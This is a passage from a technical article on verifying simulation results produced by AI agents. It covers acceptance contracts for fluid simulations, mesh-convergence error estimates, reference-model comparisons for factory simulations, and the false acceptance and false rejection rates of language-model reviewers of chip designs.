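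Lastly, Oza and colleagues tested one small model, and they acknowledge that a stronger one may judge better alone. Results from Somasekharan and colleagues suggest that it may. In their system, a version of GPT-5.5 that can read images gives the verdict on the physics from pictures of the computed flow. They planted 16 faults that the simulation program's own checks miss, and the model flagged 14. In the two it missed, they had cut the run short and changed the planned end time in the files to match, so the run looked complete. A contract that stores the required end time separately should catch this easily. The two experiments used different faults and different evidence, so their scores aren't comparable, but catching 14 of 16 faults shows that a model's verdict can have some value.

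### Errors in the checks themselves

When fixed checks decide the verdict, a faulty check can make the verdict wrong. In the first session with the step family, CFD Forge reported a fatal error in a healthy simulation at Mach 2.5. The error detector searched the program's log for certain text and matched a routine start-up line about OpenFOAM's monitoring for arithmetic errors. The model, which had been instructed to treat the checks as authoritative, proposed to stop safely. The validator approved, and the verdict was REJECT. After the authors corrected the detector, the same run passed without any new computation.

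The second bug was in the mass balance check. When a run had stopped and resumed, the code compared a record from before the break with one from after it and reported a leak that didn't exist. People had to correct the check before that run could finish.

The last column of the table shows the results for these two bugs. Every controller refused the run with the false fatal error. The run with the false leak should have been allowed to continue, but the three controllers that relied on the checks all stopped it. This was the only case where the model did better without the checks. Without them, it never saw the faulty result and asked for more running time in all five repeats.

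Both bugs caused false rejections, but a missing check causes false acceptances. In *LLM Agents as Suppliers of Physical System Models*, Frochte and Schmidt (2026) asked agents to model a battery-driven motor from measurements of its behaviour. One model matched every measurement to within about the sensor noise and passed five further experiments that no agent had seen. However, it violated conservation of energy, drawing 31.4 kilojoules of electrical energy over the first experiment and delivering 59.2 kilojoules of mechanical energy. The agent had separately fitted two constants that physics requires to be equal, and other errors in the model hid the effect. A power balance exposes the mistake at once, but Frochte and Schmidt added that check only after a delivered model had made them suspicious.

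*Validating ETCS Data with the B Mathematical Language* (2026) similarly points out that checking software can't stop a type of error in railway-signalling data if nobody has written a rule against it.

A language model can help here if it is free to question a check. For example, PolyJarvis (Zhao, Chandrasekhar and Barati Farimani, 2026), an agent from the same laboratory as CFD Forge, simulates plastics atom by atom. As in CFD Forge, code runs the simulation and determines whether it has settled. The language model reviews the plan at the start, and after that the system consults it only when standard remedies don't fix a failure. The model can then make a limited number of decisions before the run ends.

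A simulation of PTFE, the plastic in non-stick pans, failed a check on how evenly its mass was spread, with an unevenness of 0.185 against a limit of 0.11. The model identified the check as the problem. The check subtracts the unevenness that independently scattered atoms would produce, but most of the mass in PTFE sits in small bonded groups, which make it more uneven. Since no change to the simulation would help, the model ended the run and recommended correcting the check. After the researchers did so, the figure fell to 0.027 and the run finished. In a parallel run without the model, the software stopped with no explanation.

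The model found the fault and people changed the rule. That division of labour seems right, though this is only one case. The usual worry about changing a rule after a failure is that people will loosen it until they get the result they want. Zhao and colleagues could partly answer that, because all 21 runs in their main study had already passed the original check, and the change didn't turn any of them from a fail into a pass.

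A simulation can also pass PolyJarvis's checks and still be inaccurate, because the checks establish only that it has settled. Of 19 comparisons between settled simulations and laboratory measurements, 13 were within the chosen tolerances.

### Checking the set-up instead of the result

Fixed rules can also apply before the simulation starts. *PhyNiKCE* (Fan, Shi and colleagues, 2026), from Hong Kong Polytechnic University, uses them to keep a language model from combining incompatible settings, such as equations for high-speed gas with boundary conditions for slow flow. In a test of 100 runs involving a wing section and a nozzle, the share of accurate results rose from 26% with an earlier system to 51%. But 81% of the runs executed, so 30% of all runs executed without producing an accurate result.

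In 10% of all runs, the simulation was physically sound and ran to the end but did not match the request. For example, one simulated a wing at an angle of 0° instead of the requested 10°. Rules that check whether settings are compatible can't detect this error, because 0° is a valid angle. Fan and colleagues conclude that their system needs a separate validation step after the simulation.

CFD Forge has such a step, but it may not be fully protected against this error either. Its language model fills in the form at the start, and its checks compare the simulation with that form. If the model wrote Mach 3 when the user had asked for Mach 2, the result could pass every check, because both speeds are within the permitted range. The labels on the form make the mistake easy to spot if somebody reads them. Taverniers and colleagues explicitly check whether the set-up and the saved results match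 the request, and in their tests these checks caught simulations that had passed the physics checks. But their system also uses a language model to extract the requested values from the text.

### What a contract costs

Each new type of problem needs its own contract, and writing one takes expertise. For the nozzle, Oza and colleagues first ran a study without a language model. They solved the same case on four successively finer meshes, then repeated it with smaller time steps, a thinner slice of the nozzle and slightly disturbed starting conditions. They set the limits the day before the first agent session. They also had the step contract ready before its first session, but had to correct it twice after the sessions began.

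The turbulent cube shows why this work is hard to delegate. The simulation had finished without errors, and the average drag on the cube had settled, drifting by less than 0.1%. But the sideways force was still swinging back and forth, and its average size had more than doubled between the first and second halves of the final period. The check allows 25% growth, so the verdict was REJECT. The authors wrote that check after the simulation had run, though any limit below a doubling would have given the same verdict. Somebody had to know that the sideways force was worth measuring, even though the user probably cared mainly about drag. The authors haven't opened the cube family to the agent, which leaves it with two kinds of flow.

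An earlier, more flexible prototype let the language model choose the mesh and the physical model for the nozzle. The request was for a gas without friction, but the language model chose settings for a gas with friction and cited a third treatment in its explanation. The run ended with a mass imbalance of 50.8%. The current contract prevents this mistake because it doesn't let the language model choose those settings.

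Expert-written rules can also help before the verdict, which makes up for some of the effort of writing them. Taverniers and colleagues made 80 attempts at two underground-flow problems. When they gave the language model documentation and worked examples, the number of structurally valid input files rose from 5 out of 20 to 20 out of 20. But all 20 simulations passed the acceptance checks only when code prepared the whole input by fixed rules.

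Whether a contract is worth writing depends mostly on how often people will use it. A company that simulates thousands of similar nozzles can write one contract and apply the same standard to all of them. For a single unusual design, an experienced engineer could probably review the simulation in less time than it would take to write a contract. It's also hard to say how well the existing contracts would work for unfamiliar requests, because all 19 CFD Forge sessions took place during its development.

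## Comparing simulation results with references

Most of the checks in an acceptance contract concern whether the run finished, settled and conserved mass. A reference result comes from outside the run, from a textbook theory, a measurement, or another model that somebody has already checked. If the simulation agrees with the reference, the simulation is probably about right for the quantities compared in that one case. If they disagree, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which.

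The simulation result and the reference value also have to describe the same thing. AI CFD Scientist, the system built by Somasekharan and colleagues, wrote a paper about flow over a row of hills. One of its tables lists a peak wall friction of 0.028 from the simulation and 0.0031 from the reference. The paper points out that the first value comes from the slope of the next hill and the second from the valley floor. A rule applied only to the table would report a meaningless ninefold error.

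### Choosing a tolerance

No simulation matches its reference exactly, so someone has to decide how much difference is acceptable for the result's intended use. The wall bracket had a stress limit of 125 megapascals. If the simulation gives 70, the true stress could be 20% higher without changing the verdict, but if it gives 121, a true stress 4% higher would exceed the limit. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, wrote a guide to fluid simulation because applicants increasingly use it to show that casks of spent fuel stay below their temperature limits. There too, the error a reviewer can tolerate depends on how close the calculated temperature is to the limit.

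The tolerance should also be narrow enough to expose common mistakes. One way to test this is to make a mistake on purpose and see how much the result changes. In the nozzle simulations of Oza and colleagues, when a user asked for an exit radius of 37.0 mm instead of 35.4 mm, the exit pressure fell 18.5%, from 53.14 to 43.29 kilopascals. A 5% tolerance on pressure would therefore catch a 1.6 mm mistake in the radius but could miss a 0.2 mm one.

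Even the large mistake shows up only if the reference describes the nozzle the user wanted. In CFD Forge, the theoretical values are calculated from the completed form, so they can't expose a misread request either. When a user asked for an inlet pressure of 220 kilopascals instead of 200, the exit pressure rose by 10% in both the simulation and the theory, and the difference stayed at 1.83%. To catch a misreading, someone has to calculate the reference from the original request.

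### When the reference is a measurement

ASME's standard for validating fluid simulations, V&V 20, starts with the comparison error

E = S − D,

where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Both differ from the true value, which nobody knows. S contains a model error δ_model, because the equations simplify the physics, a numerical error δ_num from the mesh and the solver, and an input error δ_input from slightly wrong loads or material properties. D contains a measurement error δ_D. Subtracting D from S cancels the true value and leaves

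E = δ_model + δ_num + δ_input − δ_D.

The aim is to learn the model error. Engineers can't know the other three errors, but they can estimate how large each is likely to be. They express this as a standard uncertainty, u, which works like a standard deviation. If the three errors are independent, their combined uncertainty is

u_val = √(u_num² + u_input² + u_D²),

and the model error probably lies between E − u_val and E + u_val. Doubling u_val gives a range with roughly 95% confidence.

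Suppose a laboratory hangs the air-conditioning unit on the bracket and measures a sag of 2.00 mm, while the simulation predicts 2.10 mm. E is then 0.10 mm. If the uncertainties are 0.03 mm for the mesh, 0.06 mm for the inputs and 0.02 mm for the gauge, u_val is 0.07 mm. The model probably overestimates the sag by 0.03 to 0.17 mm. At 95% confidence the range is −0.04 to 0.24 mm, which includes zero, so the model might have no error.

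Having code accept a model whenever E is smaller than u_val is a bad rule, because a less precise measurement makes acceptance easier. Under this rule, the bracket model fails because its E of 0.10 mm is larger than the u_val of 0.07 mm. If the laboratory switches to a poor gauge with an uncertainty of 0.20 mm, u_val rises to 0.21 mm and the same model passes. A better rule requires the whole range around E to lie within a tolerance chosen in advance, so that a poor measurement makes acceptance harder.

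### The nozzle and its theory

A theoretical reference value has no measurement error, but it has error from whatever the theory leaves out. For the nozzle, Oza and colleagues used a one-dimensional theory, which treats the pressure and speed as uniform across each slice of the nozzle. It predicts an exit pressure of 54.13 kilopascals. The simulation gave 53.14, which is 1.83% lower and well within the 5% limit. The mass flow was 1.11% low and the exit Mach number 0.59% high, both within their 3% limits. Oza and colleagues call these limits "screening bounds" because the flow in a cone-shaped nozzle isn't quite uniform across a slice.

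The run that stopped after one millisecond matched the theory even better, with all its exit values within 0.7%, but it was also the run that failed its mass-balance check. The monitored quantities were still drifting by 2.0% and the flow field was changing by 1.2%, both against limits of 0.2%. The match was probably good because CFD Forge starts the simulation from the theoretical solution, and the flow may not have moved far from it after one millisecond. A rule that compared only the exit values would have accepted this unfinished run.

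The preparatory mesh study by Oza and colleagues complicates the comparison further.

| Cells in the mesh | Exit pressure (kilopascals) | Difference from theory |
|---|---|---|
| 2,112 | 53.14 | −1.8% |
| 4,752 | 52.78 | −2.5% |
| 8,448 | 52.57 | −2.9% |
| 13,200 | 52.43 | −3.2% |

A finer mesh normally solves the equations more accurately, but here it moved the answer away from the theory. Oza and colleagues suspect that the theory omits effects near the nozzle's corners, but they haven't established the cause. If they are right, the coarsest mesh agrees best because its error partly cancels the theory's. An agent told to pick the mesh that best matches the theory would pick the coarsest and least accurate of the four.

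### Estimating the remaining mesh error

The table raises the question of where the pressure would end up if the refinement continued. The usual answer is Richardson extrapolation, which NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence* summarises. It assumes that the result depends on cell size as

f(h) = f₀ + C·hᵖ,

where h is the cell size, f(h) is the result on that mesh, f₀ is the result that infinitely small cells would give, and C is a constant. The exponent p is the order of accuracy. With p = 1, halving the cells halves the error, and with p = 2 it cuts the error to a quarter.

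Let f₁ be the result on a fine mesh and f₂ the result on a coarser one whose cells are r times as large. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown f₀, and rearranging gives

error in f₁ = (f₂ − f₁) / (rᵖ − 1).

If there is a third mesh, coarser again by the same ratio, its result f₃ reveals the order:

p = ln[(f₃ − f₂) / (f₂ − f₁)] / ln r.

For the bracket's stresses of 110, 128 and 137 megapascals, p = ln(18 / 9) / ln 2 = 1. The finest result is then too low by 9 / (2 − 1) = 9 megapascals, and adding this to 137 gives 146, which matches the earlier estimate.

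Engineers usually add a safety factor. The grid convergence index, which Volupe's *Grid Convergence Index (GCI) calculator* traces to a 1993 proposal by Patrick Roache, is 1.25 times the relative change divided by (rᵖ − 1). It covers only the mesh error, so it can be small even when the model is badly wrong. Xing and Stern, in *Factors of Safety for Richardson Extrapolation*, point out that the index can also be unreasonably small. This can happen when irregular results make p look too high, which increases the divisor (rᵖ − 1).

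For the nozzle, the exit pressure changed by 0.27% between the two finest meshes, within the 0.5% that Oza and colleagues allowed. But the cell sizes in those meshes differed by a factor of only 1.25. If the order of convergence p is 1, the remaining error is 0.27 / 0.25, or about 1.1%, and the pressure would converge to about 51.9 kilopascals, 4.2% below the theoretical value. An order of about 0.6 fits the four pressures better and would put the final value 4.9% below the theoretical one.

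This is a rough extrapolation from rounded numbers, and Oza and colleagues don't report a convergence index. But it suggests that the accepted run passed so easily mainly because its mesh was coarse. A fully refined simulation would solve the equations more accurately but might only just meet the 5% limit.

### A 5% rule for very similar meshes

AI CFD Scientist applies its 5% limit to the change between a baseline mesh and one that is only about 10% finer near walls and 5% finer elsewhere. Meshes this similar will give nearly the same answer even if both answers are wrong, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. A change of 4% wouldn't raise a flag, and the formula above shows how much error could remain after it.

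| Ratio of cell sizes (r) | Remaining error if p = 1 | Remaining error if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 80% | 39% |
| 1.1 | 40% | 19% |
| 1.5 | 8% | 3.2% |
| 2 | 4% | 1.3% |

These figures depend on whether "10% finer" refers to the size of the cells or to their total number. In the paper on hills that the system wrote, the agent raised the cell counts in each block of the mesh by 10% near the walls and 5% elsewhere. The total number of mesh points rose by 14.7%, which fits an increase in both directions of a two-dimensional mesh. So r is about 1.1 near the walls and 1.05 elsewhere, and the first two rows of the table apply.

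The largest change in that study was 2.47%, in the peak friction stress on the wall. Since this was below 5%, the system accepted the baseline mesh and used it for every later run. With r = 1.1 and p = 2, a change of 2.47% implies an error of about 12% on the finer mesh and 14% on the baseline.

That estimate could be too pessimistic. The study also included a mesh coarser than the baseline. The average wall friction rose by 1.0% from that mesh to the baseline, then fell by 0.5% on the finest mesh. Richardson extrapolation assumes the results approach their final value steadily, so it doesn't apply to a quantity that reverses direction. The reversal probably means other small errors were as large as the effect of refining the mesh. In that case, the study can't show whether the mesh was fine enough.

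When a quantity changes by more than 5% between meshes, Somasekharan and colleagues flag it for Richardson extrapolation or a convergence index, and their project's documentation lists a folder for a second refined mesh. A quantity that changes by 4% is not flagged, so its error is never estimated. It would be safer to estimate the error for every quantity and apply the 5% limit to that error. With a refinement ratio of r = 1.1 and an order of accuracy of p = 2, the change between meshes would then have to stay below about 1%.

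Such small refinements are likely meant to save computing time. MDO Lab's *Grid Refinement Study*, a guide for aerodynamic simulation, notes that doubling the cell size in three dimensions reduces the number of cells by a factor of eight. Halving the cell size therefore produces eight times as many cells, while reducing it by a factor of 1.1 adds only about a third. Small refinements can save an agent a lot of computing over dozens of cases, but they provide much less information about the error.

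### Reference models for factories

Many engineering questions have no theory to compare with, so the reference has to be another model. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026) tested this approach on factory models in *Agentic discrete-event simulation for manufacturing system design*. They built a discrete-event simulator called SimuLean for agents to operate, and wrote 18 tasks ranging from a single machine to published production lines. A discrete-event simulation follows parts through machines, queues and vehicles, jumping from one event to the next, and engineers use it to predict output before they build or change a production line.

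Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, attempted each task three times on each of two versions of the simulator's interface, for 108 attempts in total. Separate software ran every finished model 100 times with different random numbers and compared it with a reference model that the authors had written. A model passed only if the whole 90% confidence interval for each difference lay within the margin, which was 5% for output and machine utilisation and 15% for queue lengths and waiting times. Noise therefore rightly counted against a model. An output 3% too high would pass if the uncertainty was 1%, but not if it was 3%.

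Of the 108 attempts, 93 produced a valid model. Two of the other 15 ended when the agent reached its limit on how much text it could process. The remaining 13 produced models that ran without an error message but gave wrong answers. Five of these came from a task in which an operator takes breaks. The agent stopped the machines during the break but left the operator assigned to an unfinished part, so the simulation counted the break as work. It showed the operator as busy 94% of the time instead of 88%, while the factory's output was correct.

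Six more failures came from one task whose text said "demand has doubled". The simulation model supplied with the task already included the doubled demand, and the agent doubled it again every time. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a second language model, made the same mistake in all three of its attempts. It's debatable whether the agent or the task is at fault, because a human engineer might easily have read the text the same way. Without this task, Opus succeeded in 93 of 102 attempts, or 91%. The reference model reflects one reading of the request, so when the request is ambiguous, a failed comparison may only show that two people would read it differently.

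Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira report that only the reference models revealed all the wrong answers. That is true by definition, because they counted an answer as wrong when it disagreed with the reference. A fairer test used 45 faults planted in correct models, such as wrong routings or capacities. Building and running the models exposed four of them, and eight general checks, such as checking that no items vanish, exposed 11. Comparison with the reference exposed 32 and missed 13. A fault that barely changes the chosen measurements will pass any comparison based on them.

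The general checks need no reference, which makes them attractive for everyday use. Across all 243 attempts in the main experiment, including those by Sonnet and with restricted tools, they flagged 16 of 30 wrong models and raised false alarms on 21 of 207 valid ones. The check that nobody is working while their station is stopped caught all 15 cases of the operator's break. However, the checks were written after the failures had been seen, so they would probably do worse on new ones. None of them detected a misread request. In one task, Sonnet twice read minutes as hours. It found the best arrangement of the line but reported an output 60 times too low.

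### An error in the published model

A company that asks an agent for a new factory model usually has no reference model, but it could have a second model built independently and compare the two. Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira tried something similar with a published design for a robotised welding workshop that makes steel joints for jackets, a type of offshore wind turbine foundation. Experts had already modelled the workshop in FlexSim, a commercial simulator. The target was one jacket per five-day working week.

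The authors wrote a specification of about 2,400 words from the original model. Opus used it to model the workshop six times in SimuLean and three times in SimPy, a Python library in which it had to write the whole model as code. The three SimPy models agreed closely, but all were about 6% slower than the published one. Since a mistake by one agent was unlikely to appear three times, the authors checked the original model stage by stage. They found that it reserved a crane in the wrong part of the building whenever workers fitted side tubes onto a joint.

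After the original model and the specification were corrected, Opus built nine new models from the corrected specification. The table gives the working days needed per jacket.

| Model | Before the correction | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Published model in FlexSim | 4.84 | 4.98 |
| Agent-built in SimPy, 3 runs each time | 5.11–5.14 | 5.00 |
| Agent-built in SimuLean, 6 runs each time | 4.86–5.12 | 4.96–5.00 |

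The error could have misled anyone approving the layout. The original figure of 4.84 days suggested that the workshop had about 3% of its time to spare. At 4.98 days it has almost none, and it met the target in only about half of the simulated runs.

A routine comparison would have favored the less faithful models, because the published model contained a mistake. If a reviewer had treated that model as correct and applied the benchmark's 5% margin to the average times, all three SimPy models would have failed and five of the six SimuLean models would have passed. Yet the SimPy models followed the specification literally, while the SimuLean models closest to the published figure came from agents that had admitted to approximating some of the rules.

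The later agreement, within 0.4%, is weaker than it looks because the corrected reference is uncertain by about 1.2%. Two other rules in the specification, on material handling, were also changed to match how the original model ran. The crane correction made the published model about 3% slower, and the three changes together made the SimPy models about 2.5% faster. The results don't separate these effects, so it's unclear how much of the original gap came from the crane.

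The agent-built models weren't fully independent either. They came from one language model reading one specification, so a shared misreading would make them agree on a wrong answer, as happened with the doubled demand. A second model is better evidence if a different language model or a person builds it from the original description of the plant. Cost is no longer much of an obstacle, since each of the first SimPy models took about 14 minutes and cost about two dollars. When two models disagree, someone who knows the plant still has to find out which one is wrong.

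## Wrong and inconsistent verdicts

Designs of known quality can expose a reviewing agent's mistakes, much as a reference result can expose a wrong simulation. A tester gives the agent a mix of sound and flawed designs without labels and counts its wrong verdicts. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed designs it accepts, and the false rejection rate is the share of sound designs it rejects.

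A third measure, agreement, is how often repeated reviews of the same evidence end in the same verdict. Agreement is easy to measure because nobody has to know the right verdict, but a reviewer can give the same wrong verdict every time.

### How many accepted designs are flawed

A manager mostly wants to know how many of the accepted designs are flawed, which neither error rate gives directly. The table shows what four imaginary reviewers would accept on average if a designing agent produced 100 brackets, of which only 10 were sound.

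| False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Flawed brackets accepted | Sound brackets accepted | Flawed share of accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 9 | 5 | 64% |
| 2% | 10% | 1.8 | 9 | 17% |
| 2% | 50% | 1.8 | 5 | 26% |

The first reviewer is right 90% of the time, yet half of the brackets it accepts are flawed, because it had 90 chances to accept a bad one and only 10 to accept a good one. If 90 of the 100 brackets were sound, the same reviewer would accept 81 good ones and one bad one. In general,

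flawed share = (1 − s)·a / [(1 − s)·a + s·(1 − r)],

where s is the fraction of designs that are sound, a is the false acceptance rate and r is the false rejection rate.

The pass rate is misleading for the same reason. The first reviewer accepts 18 brackets, which makes the designing agent look almost twice as good as it is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that a raw pass rate is too high when few items are sound and too low when most are, and that it can be corrected using the two error rates. Here the corrected rate is (0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.10) = 0.10, which is the true fraction of sound brackets. The correction requires a sample that people have also judged, and it doesn't identify which 10 brackets are sound.

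### Reviewers of chip designs

The most detailed measurement of both rates in an engineering task comes from chip design. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 language models on modules written in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. The benchmark has 114 pairs of modules. The modules in each pair share a specification, but one passes its simulation test and the other fails. In 97 pairs, the fault is a real mistake that a language model made while trying to write the circuit. Engineers planted the faults in the other 17.

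A reviewer saw the specification and only one of the two modules, and had no simulator. It judged the module correct or buggy, or abstained, and gave a confidence score and a short reason. The last column of the table applies the measured rates to a hypothetical set of 100 designs, of which only 10 are sound.

| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Both modules in a pair judged correctly | Flawed share of accepted if 10 in 100 are sound |
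|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 94.7% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 93.9% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 13.2% | 86.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 69.3% | 31% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 40.4% | 28% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 36.0% | 80% |

Eleven of the 12 models accepted at most 3.5% of the flawed modules. Their false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%, and across all models there were 325 false rejections and 59 false acceptances. Mahmud concludes that false rejection is the main obstacle to using most of these reviewers, because engineers will start to ignore a reviewer that keeps raising false alarms.

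That is right for a team whose modules are mostly sound. When most designs are flawed, small differences in false acceptance matter more, and 114 flawed modules are too few to measure them well. Gemini 3.8 Flash accepted none of the 114, but its true false acceptance rate could be as high as 3.2%, which would raise the 0% in the last column to about 25%.

The false rejections had three recurring causes. Some models misapplied the rules of Verilog. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, rejected a correct multiplier with 98% confidence because it incorrectly predicted that the circuit would truncate a number to four bits, when the language standard extends it to eight. Other models applied timing or reset-style requirements that weren't in the specification, as the airfoil reviewer did with a minimum thickness. Others rejected designs for using constructs that are legal in newer versions of the language.

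The models' confidence scores don't reliably show which verdicts are wrong. Gemma 4 31B reported full confidence on 224 of 228 modules and was wrong on about a fifth of them. The models that reasoned at length had more realistic scores.

A correct rejection can also rest on a false reason. Mahmud had other language models audit the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, and 94% named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B rejected 74% of the flawed modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with the wrong kind of reset, but they blamed a legal line of code and never mentioned the reset. The benchmark counts these rejections as successes, but in a design loop they would send the designing agent to repair the wrong line.

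The modules were small, at 6 to 134 lines, and many of the reference solutions may have been in the models' training data. None of the 12 models is among the strongest of late 2026, and a reviewer that could run a simulator would probably also do better.

### Reasoning before the verdict

In the standard test, the models had to write the verdict first and the reason second. A language model writes its answer in order, so unless it has already reasoned in a hidden draft, it gives a verdict before working anything out. One module was supposed to output 1 when its two inputs matched. Gemma 4 marked it correct, then worked through the logic, found that the module did the opposite, and wrote that the implementation was buggy, but the recorded verdict was still "correct". Fifteen responses contained this kind of contradiction.

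Mahmud then put the reason before the verdict and told the models to trace the circuit step by step before deciding. All 15 contradictions disappeared, and accuracy rose by 11 to 16 percentage points in three models that normally give short answers. Mahmud then tested each change separately on those three models. Putting the reason first raised accuracy by about 8 points on average. Telling the models to trace the circuit while leaving the verdict first tripled the length of their answers and lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Both changes together raised accuracy by 13 points.

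Models that already reasoned at length gained little, which fits this explanation.

GPT-4.1 became more accurate overall but accepted more flawed modules. Its false rejection rate fell from 58.8% to 19.3%, while its false acceptance rate rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. GPT-4.1 mini changed in the same way, with false acceptances rising from 2.6% to 14.0%. Accuracy still went up because the benchmark contains as many sound modules as flawed ones. If only 10 designs in 100 were sound, the flawed share of what GPT-4.1 accepts would rise from 28% to 49%. Gemma 4's false rejections fell from 38.6% to 15.8%, and its false acceptances stayed at 3.5%.

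### Several reviewers, or one reviewer several times

Repeating a review and taking the majority verdict removes random mistakes, but most of the mistakes in this benchmark weren't random. Mahmud asked three models for five verdicts on each module, using a setting that lets their answers vary. Each model gave the same verdict all five times on 93–94% of the modules. GPT-5.4 was wrong all five times on 28 modules, so majority voting could not correct those verdicts. Voting did not improve any model's accuracy, and lowered it by up to 1.3 points.

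*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found the same problem in a general test of language-model judges. Votes from copies of one model had a correlation of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models. By a standard formula, n votes with correlation ρ are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes at a correlation of 0.95 and about 1.3 at 0.68.

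Different models make more varied mistakes. A majority vote of Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was right on 98.2% of the chip modules, while five votes from Haiku alone were right on 96.1%. That difference is small enough to be chance. Mahmud also picked this trio after seeing the results. When the trio was chosen on one part of the data and tested on another, accuracy was 97.4%, the same as Haiku's single verdict. The trio did much better than five votes from GPT-5.4, which were right on 83.3%, but the trio's models were also better reviewers individually.

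Using two models is more useful if disagreement between them is treated as a result. Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules, and 217 of those verdicts were correct. Marking the other nine inconclusive and sending them to a simulator would take little extra work and avoid most of the remaining errors.

Models from different companies can share mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared specialised judging models with three general language models. When one of the specialised models was wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 58% of the time, compared with the 27% expected if their errors were independent. If all the reviewers are biased towards acceptance, a majority vote will be too. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested language models that check feedback on students' programs. It found that letting a minority of reviewers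 veto an item worked better than a majority vote, but the veto's accuracy was still limited because each reviewer missed many invalid items.

### When the answer key is wrong

Measured error rates are accurate only if the labels are correct. In software and chip testing, a test oracle determines whether an output is right, and RTLReviewBench uses a simulation test as its oracle. Mahmud found that in six of the initial 120 pairs, the "flawed" module was logically equivalent to the correct one. These modules failed only because of how the simulator handles the first instant of a run, or because an artificial delay put their output out of step with the test.

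The models had mostly accepted these modules, and the benchmark had counted those acceptances as errors. Removing the six pairs halved the number of apparent false acceptances, from 118 to 59. The pairs had also made most models appear to miss 30–50% of the faults from one code generator. After the correction, nine of the 12 models missed none.

This audit took place after the models had run, and it made them look better, which could invite suspicion. Mahmud therefore also reports the results for all 120 pairs, where Haiku's false acceptance rate is 8.3% instead of 3.5%.

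The answer key also had an error in the other direction, labelling a faulty module as correct. The module disagreed with one entry in a table in the specification, and its test didn't catch the difference. All 12 models read the specification properly and rejected the module. This still counts as a false rejection for every model, and it is one of only two for Haiku.

### Planted faults and an image-based check

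An evaluator who plants faults knows for certain which designs are faulty, but planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on 42 circuits, planting each fault by changing a single operation or value in the correct version. Across all models, the reviewers accepted 28 of 504 modules with natural faults and 9 of 504 with planted ones. This is probably because a planted fault stands out from the code around it, whereas a language model's own mistake, the kind reviewing agents mostly face, is in code that the model wrote to look right.

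AI CFD Scientist's image-based check caught 14 of 16 planted faults. Somasekharan and colleagues made the faults using copies of four simulations that the system had already accepted: a jet, flow over a step, flow over hills and flow through a channel. For each simulation, they deleted a requested output in one copy, changed the request to demand an impossible value in another, overwrote data with zeros or similar invalid values in a third, and cut the run short in a fourth.

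The check caught all 12 faults of the first three types. It also caught the shortened runs for the step and the hills, but missed those for the jet, which had stopped at time 0.5 instead of 8, and the channel, which had stopped at 500 instead of 5,000. The planned end times in the files had also been changed, so the pictures looked complete, and the prompt included no question about whether the run was long enough for the flow to settle.

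The test measured false alarms on only four undamaged copies, and the check flagged all four. It also flagged 14 of the 16 faulty ones (88%). Flagging everything would have caught all 16 faults with no more false alarms, so the 14 catches are weak evidence that the check can tell sound simulations from faulty ones.

Somasekharan and colleagues have a reasonable explanation for the rejections of undamaged copies. The request used for those copies mentioned outputs, such as a frequency spectrum, that the test setup didn't draw, and the model correctly noted that they were missing. In normal use the system draws more figures, and the check had accepted the same four simulations under those conditions. In the four main studies, it flagged only 7 of the 21 runs that had passed the earlier checks, but nobody has established how many of those 21 verdicts were right. A useful estimate of the false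 rejection rate would need many more sound cases, with the full set of figures.

### The same evidence, a different verdict

The temperature setting controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers. At temperature 0, the model always chooses the most likely next piece of text, so the same input should give the same output. But tiny differences in how the provider's computers round numbers can change a word early in the answer, and the text after it can then change too.

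Oza and colleagues got inconsistent verdicts on the turbulent cube, whose sideways force was still growing when the simulation ended. They sent the same evidence to the same model three times at temperature 0. Twice, the model concluded that the flow was still developing and proposed continuing the run. Once, it concluded that the computation was unstable and proposed stopping. The evidence included a count of six warnings from the simulation program but not their text. The warnings were routine notices about the precision of time values, but a model given only the count could mistake them for signs of trouble.

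The model did not propose accepting the result in any of the three calls, so the inconsistency would have wasted some work but would not have let a bad simulation pass. In a separate test with different instructions, the model gave the same diagnosis of the cube all five times.

More worryingly, in their comparison of controllers, the model judging alone accepted a flawed nozzle run in two of five repeats. If its true chance of accepting that run is 40%, a designing agent that submits the same result three times has a 78% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.6³). A record of every verdict, including refusals, makes such resubmissions easy to notice.

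The model wrongly accepted the tall step all five times. If consistency were the only measure, that verdict would look more reliable than the model's verdicts on the nozzle.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) estimated how many times a model judge must repeat a review to reach a stable verdict. It used 29 tasks in which the judge compares or scores answers, and treated the majority verdict of 50 runs as the reference. On average, it took 11 runs for the majority to match that reference with 95% probability. That many repeats is practical for a text review that takes a few seconds, but the majority only shows what the model usually concludes, which may be wrong.

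### Borderline numbers, wording and pressure

Small changes to the evidence or the request can also change a verdict. Verdicts are less reliable, for example, when a number is near a limit. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) tested language models on comparing 5,000 pairs of lengths or masses with units. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, was less accurate when the two quantities were close together.

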